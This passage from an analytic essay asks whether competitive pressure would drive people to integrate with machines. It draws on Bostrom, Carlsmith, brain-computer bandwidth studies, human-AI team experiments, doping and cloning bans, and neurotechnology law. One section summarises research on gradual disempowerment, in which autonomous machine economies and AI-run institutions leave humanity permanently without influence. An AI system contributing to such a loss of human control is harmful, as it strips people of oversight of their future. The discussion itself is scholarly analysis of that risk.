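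Bostrom doubts that a small minority could hold on to its property for ever. The majority might seize it, or pass laws that transferred it little by little. But he does not think a war between the two types would necessarily wipe out the weaker one, because each side would probably include both types. Unmodified people who joined the winning alliance early could bargain for protection, and that protection might last if advanced minds could make permanently binding agreements.

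Rising land prices could also hurt unmodified people. The table treats resources as one thing that can keep growing, but the amount of land on Earth is fixed, so modified people would bid up its price as they grew richer. An unmodified family that owned a farm could keep it by refusing to sell, but one that rented would compete for the lease with a group 99 times as rich as its own.

Some unmodified people might also get implants. Suppose that those who do so each year take 2% of the unmodified group's resources with them. The group's remaining resources then shrink by 1% a year instead of growing by 1%, and after 460 years the original 99 units have become about 1. The group is then well on its way to extinction, even though nobody has stolen from it. Bostrom says that to prevent this, at least as much would have to flow back to the group.

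All these figures depend on a gap of two percentage points lasting for centuries. If the gap were 0.2 points, the two groups would take about 2,300 years to hold equal shares. If the two-point gap closed after a hundred years, the unmodified would still hold 93% of the total. Gaps between countries often narrow when poorer countries adopt the methods of richer ones, but here, adopting the faster group's methods would mean becoming modified. There is no modified population to measure, so nobody knows whether there would be a gap.

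### Do human values slow anyone down?

The gap might come from saving habits rather than human nature. Suppose both groups earn 4% a year on what they own, and the unmodified spend three-quarters of those earnings on music, holidays and children while the modified spend a quarter. Their holdings then grow by 1% and 3% a year, as in the table. But unmodified people could keep up by saving more.

Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) discusses a general form of this reply, which he calls, following Paul Christiano, the strategy-stealing assumption. Someone who wants a universe of happy people and someone who wants a universe of paperclips both need resources first. They can compete for those resources in exactly the same way until they spend them, so the first person's better values are no handicap. Selection would then favour patient people, whether kind or cruel, because those who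 care most about the distant future save the most and end up owning most of it.

The argument is especially persuasive for the settlement of space. A probe that travelled to other stars and built copies of itself would have to carry a huge number of technical instructions. Adding instructions to create good lives once the expansion was over would add almost nothing to its weight. Even if they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years, and luck would matter far more. The expansion of the universe also limits how far any probe can ever get, so a tiny disadvantage can't build up forever. Digital minds, unlike human parents, could also pass on their values exactly.

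Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that the assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is beings he calls locusts, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which no one with a use for the galaxy would do. Others couldn't bargain with them to stop, because the locusts don't care about what they waste. Good values might bring other handicaps, such as a refusal to lie or exploit, the need to protect fragile human bodies, and the effort of making sure that successors keep the same values. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) adds that people who are content to pursue their current values with their current resources must accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer.

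How much the reply helps depends on whether the value can be postponed. Someone who wants there to be happy people in a million years can spend this weekend working towards that, but someone who wants to see her mother this weekend would have to give up the visit. If unmodified people kept up with their rivals by putting off rest, friendship and family life for a thousand generations, they would lose the way of life they were trying to protect. All that remained might be an instruction to restore it, left to beings who had never lived that way.

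Joan could avoid the delay if machines competed on her behalf. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a security guard to protect one's children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it and the children benefit. If the machines brought Joan the proceeds, she could stay as she is and still keep up, as long as they kept working for her.

### Could competition preserve play and consciousness?

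Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that human values came from fierce competition. Play and curiosity make animals explore, affection wins them allies who help when they are in trouble, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Where competition is weak, he argues, creatures mostly drift at random towards things that nobody values. Competition also does not have to make everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single type has taken over. When one type becomes very common, other types that can exploit its weaknesses do better, which keeps the population varied.

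Bostrom considers a related argument about behaviour with no obvious use. Our Stone Age ancestors had much less to spare than we do, but they seem to have danced and joked anyway. Biologists explain some such behaviour as a signal that is hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer such tails get healthy mates. If future minds also had to prove their quality, they might do it with poetry, or by being conscious.

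Bostrom has three answers. First, much of the display in nature is for attracting mates, which uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce. Second, auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify what it was capable of, much as a bank checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch. Third, a signal can be costly without being valuable in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

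The second answer seems the strongest, because it also applies to much of what Millidge describes. He thinks that values like ours evolve only among beings that have roughly equal power, gain from cooperating, remember who cheated them and cannot calculate every consequence. A mind that could work out exactly when stealing would benefit it would have no use for a rule against stealing. Millidge concedes that advanced AIs might not meet these conditions, since they might merge, read one another's thoughts or differ enormously in power. The same could be true of uploads. People with implants would still be separate and fairly equal, so his argument is more reassuring about Joan's middle years than about her last upgrade.

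Competition would also preserve a trait only as far as it was useful. It might preserve Joan's curiosity about tax law but not about birds. Carlsmith doubts that the incentive to cooperate would produce much kindness to the weak, who have little to offer in return. He is more hopeful about consciousness. Nobody knows whether every intelligent being that can model itself is conscious, but if so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing intelligence.

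### People who refuse the machines

Some of the fastest-growing communities in the rich world use the least technology. The Amish of North America, who do without many modern devices, have doubled in number about every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children stay. That is roughly 3.5% a year, faster than the modified people's resources grow in the table. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a related Christian group who farm in communes and, unlike the Amish, use modern machinery. A study published in 1953 found that Hutterite women had nine children on average, though their families have since become smaller. He also cites a study in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education. If well-educated people were the most eager to buy implants, selection by birth would work against integration.

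This is a good objection to the idea that selection must always favour the more mechanised. But the table measures resources, and large families don't necessarily bring a larger share of them. The Amish need farmland or jobs for their children, and they rely on their neighbours' hospitals, customers and police. They also can't keep growing at the present rate, which would turn some 400,000 Amish into eight billion in less than 300 years. They would run out of land long before then.

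Bostrom uses the Hutterites to show that a culture can restore high fertility much faster than genes could, so population growth might use up humanity's surplus resources even if nobody ever uploaded. The people in that crowded world would be poor but entirely human. Selection would favour beings that are less human only once beings could multiply without having babies. A community that doubles every twenty years could not keep pace with uploads that doubled every week, and its survival would depend on whether the uploads left its farms alone.

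## Whether enhanced humans could keep up with machines alone

Joan gets an implant to compete with Mark. In the game they played for a bonus, the more integrated worker always won, but both players were people. Their employer could also buy the software and employ neither of them. If a machine does accounts better alone than with Joan attached, nobody will pay her to integrate, and competition will favour machines with no human part. Integration would then be a passing stage, or might never spread beyond a few enthusiasts.

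### The case for merging

People who want to merge with AI usually start from this worry. Erler and Müller summarise Elon Musk as arguing that progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear.

Musk thinks the problem is communication. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said in 2018. "You just can't communicate through your fingers." On this view, someone may see what is wrong with a tax return in a second but need a minute to type it. A fast enough link between brain and computer would remove the delay and let the person work with AI almost as one system.

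In *The Merge*, Sam Altman (2017) argues that if two species both want to be the dominant one, and only one can be, they will fight. He says a merger would put humans and machines on the same team, ideally one whose members all care about one another. This could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merger, he expects humanity to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

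Torres collects other statements by Altman that vary in tone. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that the extreme version of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. In 2025 he wrote that the merge "happens slowly". On 1 May 2026 he tweeted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them". Torres reads this tweet as an attempt to calm the public. It's consistent with the earlier statements if Altman hopes to elevate people by merging them with machines, but it's unclear from the tweet whether he does.

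Ray Kurzweil wants to enlarge the brain itself. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that during the 2030s tiny machines will connect the outer layers of people's brains to computers in the cloud, where part of their thinking will happen. Whether people could keep up with AI would then hardly be a question, because the AI would be part of them. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional gives a more political reason for hurrying. It doubts that humans can keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion with machines.

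### Ten bits a second

If the brain is the slow part, a faster link to it won't help much. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option from about a thousand (2¹⁰).

Their simplest derivation uses a typist. An expert types 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, and a word has about 5 characters. With 26 letters to choose from, each character might seem to carry nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the true figure is about 1 bit. The typist's rate is therefore

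2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters. How hard they hit the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

If slow fingers were the bottleneck, people should be able to take in information much faster than they can act on it. Zheng and Meister test this with a sport in which competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and took only slightly longer to turn the faces. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The highest rates in their survey, for reading and recognising objects, are between 28 and 50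 bits a second. The light-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain, wired to a computer, would communicate with it at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Results from implant trials are roughly consistent with this prediction. Neuralink's fastest participants have matched the rate of an able-bodied person using a mouse, which is also about 10 bits a second, although researchers calculate the rate differently for cursor control.

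A faster link could still save Joan time. Suppose a return takes her an hour, of which she spends 20 minutes deciding what to do and 40 minutes reading and typing. An interface that made the reading and typing ten times as fast would cut the total to 24 minutes. A perfect one would cut it to 20, so she could never work more than three times as fast. That would give her a large advantage over Mark but help very little against software that finishes a return in one minute.

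Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. However, he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which make up most of accountancy.

Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics also points to the body. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, given 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, measured ten times a second (14 × log₂10 × 10). But this treats every posture as equally likely and unrelated to the one a tenth of a second earlier, so it overstates how much information the movements carry. He argues more convincingly that reading a slow signal can require a detailed sensor,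 much as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to obtain a few characters from a number plate. He also points out that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, even if a spoken description would contain all the information they needed. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that an implant would help Joan compete with software.

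The most open question is whether people think faster than they can express their thoughts. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that existing measurements can't rule this out because they all come from people using their natural bodies, but he doubts that faster inner thought would help much. An interface that read more of a user's brain would also pick up words she was about to reject and actions she was about to cancel, so she would have to confirm which ones she meant. Software could guess instead, and OpenAI, in *Investing in Merge Labs*, expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent". But less of the result would come from the user as the software guessed more.

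Kurzweil's plan avoids the limit by adding hardware that does the thinking. Uploading avoids it too. If Joan's upload ran a thousand times as fast as her brain, her 10 bits a second would become 10,000. But neither option exists, and the pressure premise requires integration to give an advantage at every step. If Joan were uncompetitive at every stage before the last, her employer would have no reason to pay for the upgrades that led to it. Even as an upload, she would compete with software designed for accountancy from the start. And if Kurzweil's hardware did 99.9% of somebody's thinking, a rival might do better by using the hardware alone.

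A slow person can still usefully direct a fast machine, as long as the few bits she supplies are better than the ones the machine would have produced by itself. Even one bit can matter a great deal, and a verdict of guilty or not guilty contains no more than that, however many months the trial took. But if she only has to supply a few bits, she can send them by telephone and doesn't need a brain implant.

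### Teams of people and machines

Chess provided the best early evidence that a person and a computer together could beat either alone. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Such human-computer teams later became known as centaurs. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with their computers could beat a strong computer, and even a stronger player who used a computer badly.

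The advantage of having a human partner lasted perhaps fifteen years, until chess programs had improved so much that a person who overruled one was usually making a mistake. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. It played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, and won 28 and drew the rest. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly all games now end in draws.

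Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone. Combining the two improved results when people were the better partner and worsened them when the AI was. Teams seemed more promising at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, but few of the experiments tested this. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most involved AI much weaker than today's.

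People who use a chatbot can still do worse than the chatbot alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Members of the public did even worse when Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, asked 1,298 people in the UK what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what the patient should do. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out important symptoms, and some overlooked a correct suggestion.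 A faster link would not have helped them, because they didn't know what to mention or which suggestions to trust. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the chatbots working alone received the complete written case, whereas in real life somebody has to notice the symptoms and report them.

A different way of combining people with AI worked better. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues merged doctors' answers to more than 2,000 written cases with those of five AI models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. The doctors never talked to the models, so this is evidence for asking several advisers, not for joining anyone to a machine. All three medical studies used models from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern in the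 pooled experiments holds, people will find it harder to improve on stronger models.

Joan could become a liability without getting any worse at her job. Suppose the software makes a mistake on 5% of returns, and each mistake costs the firm 400. Joan checks every return. She catches 60% of the mistakes, which saves an average of 12 per return, but she also introduces mistakes into 1% of the correct returns, which costs an average of 3.80. Her checking is worth 8.20 per return, so if her wages come to 5 per return, she keeps her job. Then a new version of the software makes mistakes on only 1% of returns. Joan now saves 2.40 per return and costs 3.96, so the firm would do better without her even if she worked for nothing. An implant that let her check twice as fast would halve her wages per return, but she would be just as likely to introduce mistakes.

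A tax accountant would still be useful if she knew something the software didn't, such as that a client was about to get divorced. She might also be better at finding out what a client really wants, or the law might require a person to sign the return and take the blame for mistakes. These contributions could stay valuable much longer than her skill at arithmetic. Most of them depend on her relations with other people, which an implant would do little to improve.

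### Losing influence while staying human

If machines do better alone, people may lose their place in the economy without changing themselves. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe how this could become dangerous. In their scenario, AI systems gradually replace workers until machines do most of the trading and even most of the consuming, which they consider bleak but not yet a threat to survival. Companies that run without people then take over mining, forestry and manufacturing, and supply one another. Once these companies can sustain and expand an economy by themselves, humans have nothing to offer them and so cannot influence them through trade.

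The companies could harm people without being hostile. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, and a growing machine economy might use up resources they need or produce waste that harms them. Nobody would have decided to build this economy as a whole, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger also worry that people who leave all their work to machines may grow mentally and physically weaker, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they still control.

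*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from the economy to governments and culture. Kulveit and colleagues say these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them reasonably content. If machines did the work, paid for the state and defended it, rulers would have less reason to listen to anybody. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that suited them, while AI produced more of what people read and believed. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way without any AI trying to seize power.

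| Premise | Human-machine integration | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Machines can replace parts of people | Machines need only replace people's work |
| Pressure | More integrated people win | Firms and states that use fewer people win |
| No restraint | Needed | Needed |
| Loss | People stop being human | Not needed |
| Catastrophe | What replaces humanity is worth far less | People permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives |

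Displacement requires less advanced technology, because a firm can automate Joan's job without knowing how her brain works. It also raises no question about when she stops being human. But the argument needs a reason to think that displaced people would be powerless, since they might own the machines and live well on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that secure ownership depends on the state enforcing it, and that the state would no longer depend on its citizens.

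Economists sometimes answer fears of displacement with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that people could profitably trade with machines that were better than them at everything. If software can do either research or tax returns but earns far more from research, its owner may make more money by leaving the returns to a human accountant. The accountant would then have work, but it might not pay enough to live on. If another copy of the software costs a penny an hour to run, the accountant can't charge much more than a penny for what it does in an hour. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but they cost more to feed than their work was worth, and their number on American farms collapsed.

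### Merger, displacement or protection

The pressure premise predicts the path of *merger*, in which people with machine parts keep outperforming machines without people, all the way to uploading. This requires human brains to keep contributing something that isn't available more cheaply elsewhere, or enhancement to improve as fast as AI does. So far AI has improved much faster. No implant has yet enhanced a healthy person, but software can already draft a tax return, so Joan may lose her job before anyone offers her the first implant.

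Altman argues for merging as a way to prevent a conflict of interests between humans and AI, so his argument doesn't depend on which does better work. But a merger would prevent that conflict only if few powerful machines remained separate from humans. If firms could still build AI without a human component, and it did better, merged people would be in the same position as everyone else. It is also unclear why a looser merger, such as close friendship with a chatbot, would give a person and an AI the same interests, since even close friends can have conflicting interests.

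*Displacement* follows if machines do better alone and nothing protects the people they replace. Zheng and Meister expect something like it on the roads, which engineers designed for drivers who think at 10 bits a second. They write that when the last human driver retires, we can rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits a second, and that people should then keep off them, as snails should now. Displacement could end in extinction, or it could leave people comfortable and unmodified but with little say over what happens to them. Humanity would then survive as a species, and people might have more time than ever for their families.

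On the path of *protected human roles*, people keep some work that machines could do better. Chess took this path after centaurs (human-computer teams) declined. A phone can now beat the world champion, but people still pay to watch the championship, and a player who consults a computer during a game is cheating. People might similarly prefer a human nurse or priest, and the law could require human jurors. Such roles would discourage integration, because a chess player with an engine in her head would be disqualified. Someone also has to pay for them. Chess professionals live on money that spectators and sponsors earn elsewhere, so a whole population could live this way only if people kept owning a good part of what the machines produced.

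Different kinds of work could follow different paths at the same time, and people might choose implants even where they brought no advantage. An accountant afraid of losing her job may buy a device because she believes it will help her keep it, or because her colleagues have bought one, as students take study drugs of doubtful value. If the device doesn't help, she will have had brain surgery and her employer will still replace her.

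## Whether the process could be slowed or stopped

A ban on implants would give Joan and Mark 5 each in their game instead of 2, so both might vote for it. The no-restraint premise is that neither a ban nor anyone's private refusal would halt the process. Bostrom's 2004 paper contains the best-known argument for something close to this premise, but he draws the more hopeful conclusion that people could steer their own evolution, provided the whole world acted together.

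### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that uncontrolled competition would eventually eliminate eudaemonic agents, the conscious beings who live for more than work. He then reasons roughly as follows.

1. If only some people hold back, those who don't will outgrow them, so people have to coordinate their restraint.
2. They could stop the fiercest competitors from coming into existence, or they could change the rules so that fierce competition no longer pays.
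3. Stopping them from coming into existence would fail.
4. Markets would not change the rules by themselves.
5. A state that changed the rules alone would fall behind states that didn't.

*Conclusion:* only a singleton, a single power over the whole world, could keep evolution on a good course.

The third step relies on the point that error-free copying would not stop new kinds of competitor from appearing. To prevent them, society would have to ban personal experiments and never reorganise itself. Bostrom considers such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Even these restrictions would not be enough, because the keenest competitors already exist, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population.

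The remaining option is to change the rules. Bostrom prefers to tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds like ours. A ban would be crude, because outsourcing may be the most efficient way to do many jobs. Suppose Joan, an upload with a whole mind, earns 8 a day, while a rival assembled from rented modules earns 10. A tax of 2 on the rival and a subsidy of 1 for Joan would leave the rival with 8 and Joan with 9. On a job where the rival earned 20, it would still come out ahead after the tax, so society would keep the largest gains from outsourcing. Bostrom wants to stop the modules from taking over the resources that eudaemonic agents live on, but not to eliminate them, because they could be as useful to those agents as other species are to us.

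Bostrom argues that people who value whole minds might still not pay to preserve them, partly because the survival of such minds is a public good. A million people might all want playful, affectionate beings to exist in the distant future, but each person's savings would make almost no difference to whether such beings survived. Each person would therefore spend the money on something else, and the beings would disappear, even though everyone would have preferred to contribute to a fund that saved them.

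The fifth step is that selection continues among countries even when one country stops it among its own people by taxing the modules. That country gets less work done than a neighbour without the tax, and the neighbour grows faster.

### Would anything less be enough?

The fifth step is the weakest. If two countries start out equally rich, and the one with the tax grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first country's share of their combined wealth falls to a third after 70 years. But it still grows richer, as the unmodified people did while their share shrank, and it can go on subsidising Joan for as long as nobody forces it to stop. A country that falls behind does not always have to give in, since many small countries have survived for centuries next to much larger ones.

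A defensive alliance could make this safer. If an attacker needs three times the defenders' resources to win, and the two sides start out equal, the defenders could hold out for about 110 years at the same gap in growth. If the alliance starts with 80% of the world's resources, it could hold out for about 250 years. Unless the gap closes, size alone can't keep the alliance safe permanently, although weapons that deter an attacker of any size might. Bostrom is thinking of uploads, whose numbers could double within days. If the gap were one percentage point a day instead of a year, the alliance with 80% would hold out for about 250 days.

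The global minimum tax suggests how a limited agreement could work. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If a company pays less in one country, others can collect the difference, so a country gains little by undercutting the rest. An alliance could similarly tax imports made with rented modules. This would put pressure on outsiders only while they needed to sell to the alliance, and a self-sufficient machine economy might not need to. Such agreements are also fragile. In 2025 the United States withdrew its support for the minimum tax, and the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

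Secure property rights would be enough to keep humans in existence if the owners neither sold their property nor turned into something else. Bostrom would not be satisfied with these rights alone, because he also cares about resources in space that nobody owns yet, which the fastest competitors would reach first. Property rights also have to be enforced. A state can protect Joan's farm from her neighbours, but it needs an army or an alliance to protect the farm from another state.

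Bostrom's conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because he defines a singleton very broadly. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. A singleton might hardly interfere with people's lives. A treaty that reliably controlled the copying of uploads might come close to qualifying. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to accept but less informative, since almost any arrangement that worked permanently would count. It doesn't specify how much power the arrangement would need.

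### Doping

Elite sport is a lot like Joan and Mark's game, with drugs in place of implants. Sports authorities have banned doping for decades and test athletes' blood and urine.

Ulrich and colleagues (2018) questioned 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011 for *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*. Chance decided which of two questions each athlete answered, and the researchers didn't know which it was, so they couldn't tell whether a yes was an admission of doping. Suppose a third of the athletes answer a harmless question to which half the honest answers are yes, and the rest are asked whether they have doped. If 46% of all the athletes say yes, the harmless question accounts for about 17 percentage points. The other 29 points come from the two-thirds asked about doping, so about 44% of that group said they had doped.

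The survey estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the world athletics championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the drug tests at these events were positive. The comparison is a little unfair, because tests detect only recent use of certain substances. The survey may also have overestimated doping. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi and colleagues, 2022) reported results from a different anonymous method used at the same events, which gave about 21% and 11%. But even 21% is about forty times the rate of positive tests at the world championships.

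The ban on doping has probably still achieved something. The women's world records in the shot put and discus, set in 1987 and 1988, stood for more than thirty-five years, perhaps because better testing made the heavy doses of that period too risky. Even a ban that some people evade leaves many others unmodified, and the argument that humanity could be lost through integration depends on nearly everyone changing. Whether such a ban would be enough depends on what the evaders do next. An illegal upload could have a much larger effect than a sprinter who wins a medal by doping, because it could make a million copies of itself.

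Athletes who reject the doping ban can now compete elsewhere. At the first Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, competitors could use drugs that other events prohibit. According to organisers' figures reported in *Enhanced Games* (Muller, 2026), 38 of the 42 athletes doped under medical supervision over eight weeks. Winners received $250,000, with a bonus of $1 million for beating a world record. Only one swimmer, Kristian Gkolomeev, earned the bonus. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the record, wearing a kind of suit that the Olympics have long banned.

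The drugs taken at the Enhanced Games made surprisingly little visible difference. According to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026), athletes who said they were clean won three of the 22 events, although only about a tenth of the competitors were not doping. There were too few competitors, and they took the drugs for too short a time, to show how much doping helps. Most of the fastest athletes evidently stayed away. Tristan Evelyn won the women's 100 metres in a time too slow to get past the heats of the 2025 world championships, according to LBC.

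The ban survived this challenge partly because sports federations control the recognition athletes most want. World Aquatics called the event a "circus", and no federation will recognise its records. Many athletes value an Olympic medal more than a large cheque because of who awards it. But Joan's clients want their tax returns done, and a return is just as useful to them if the accountant who prepared it has a forbidden implant.

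### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1996, researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after making 277 cloned embryos. Many people expected human clones to follow, and in 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced one, without ever offering proof. About seventy countries have banned reproductive cloning. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. The United States still has no federal ban. Even so, no case of a cloned human has been confirmed.

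Restraint on gene editing has failed at least once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found policies on the subject in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it.

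No scientist has publicly shown another such birth since, but interest has revived. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. The company says it won't proceed unless the research shows that editing can be made safe.

The table compares these cases with implants and uploads.

| Practice | Can outsiders detect it? | Advantage to a cheat | Who could cheat? |
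| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doping | Often not, since some drugs soon leave the body | Potentially large | Any athlete with a supplier |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes, by comparing the child's genes with the donor's | Very small | A few specialised laboratories |
| Germline editing | Not easily, unless someone talks | Small so far | More laboratories, with the help of a fertility clinic |
| Implants for work | Yes, with a scan | None yet, perhaps large later | A few companies and their surgeons |
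| Uploads | Perhaps not, since copying leaves no trace on a body | Potentially enormous | Eventually anyone with enough computers |

The restraint people have shown over human cloning barely tests the premise that restraint will fail, because there was little pressure to clone. A cloned child gives her parents no advantage over other parents. Gene editing offers slightly more, but parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually screen their embryos instead, and any career advantage would take twenty years to appear. Athletes are under strong pressure to dope, and many have broken the ban.

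Today's brain implants should be easier to police than steroids in sport, because a surgeon has to open the skull or thread a device through a vein, and few companies can make the equipment. A government could inspect those companies much more easily than it could check every athlete for drugs. Armies are the most likely exception, because they can keep their work secret and fear what their rivals might be doing. Policing would also become harder if interfaces no longer needed surgery, and much harder if minds could run as software. Anyone who wants restraint to work therefore has a reason to start early, though nobody yet knows whether the technology will develop far enough to need it.

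### Current law on neurotechnology

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that scientific and technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, and that the law especially protect brain activity and information derived from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023, after Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, complained that the American company Emotiv kept his brain data from a headset he had bought. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine whether the device met Chilean requirements. The ruling concerned data and consent and did not forbid people to enhance themselves, although the amendment lets lawmakers restrict how people use neurotechnology.

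American states have mostly followed the same path. Colorado passed the first law on neural data in 2024, and four more states had followed by the summer of 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that in Colorado and Montana, companies need a person's express consent to collect such data, and that in those states and California, they must let people delete it. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that the three states' laws aim to protect the data, not to regulate the AI that might use it. Delaware became the sixth state in September 2026. From January 2027, its law will require companies to get opt-in consent before processing neural data, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses*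 (2026).

Legal definitions of neural data also differ. Connecticut's law covers only measurements of the central nervous system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, so it would not cover data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm.

Vermont's law comes closest to addressing the worry about losing one's humanity. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality." Joan authorised all her alterations, so this right would not protect her. The act the governor signed in May contains no penalties and no provision letting individuals sue, although Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes the bill as having such a provision. The act also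 leaves the definitions to a report due in January 2027.

US senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. According to Captain Compliance's *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*, it would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and to recommend protections. The FDA has more power over implants, since a company must show it that a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. That would be hard to show for an implant meant for healthy people, at least until the surgery became safer. Researchers seeking money from the EU's Horizon Europe programme face ethics guidance on human enhancement, which *Beyond human limits* traces to guidelines that the European Commission endorsed in 2021.

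UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, goes furthest. According to the guide published by UNESCO's national commissions, it asks states to keep neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary and not to use it to optimise the performance of healthy children. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that states should also prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" to use enhancements, and any enhancement that undermines human dignity, identity or equal opportunity.

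A ban on indirect pressure would target exactly Joan's situation. But the Recommendation is not binding, and it is hard to see how a state could enforce this part of it. Joan will feel the pressure as long as Mark's implant wins him promotions. To remove that pressure, the state would have to stop employers from rewarding his speed or stop him from having the implant. None of the state laws described here does either for an adult who consents.

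### What restraint could cost

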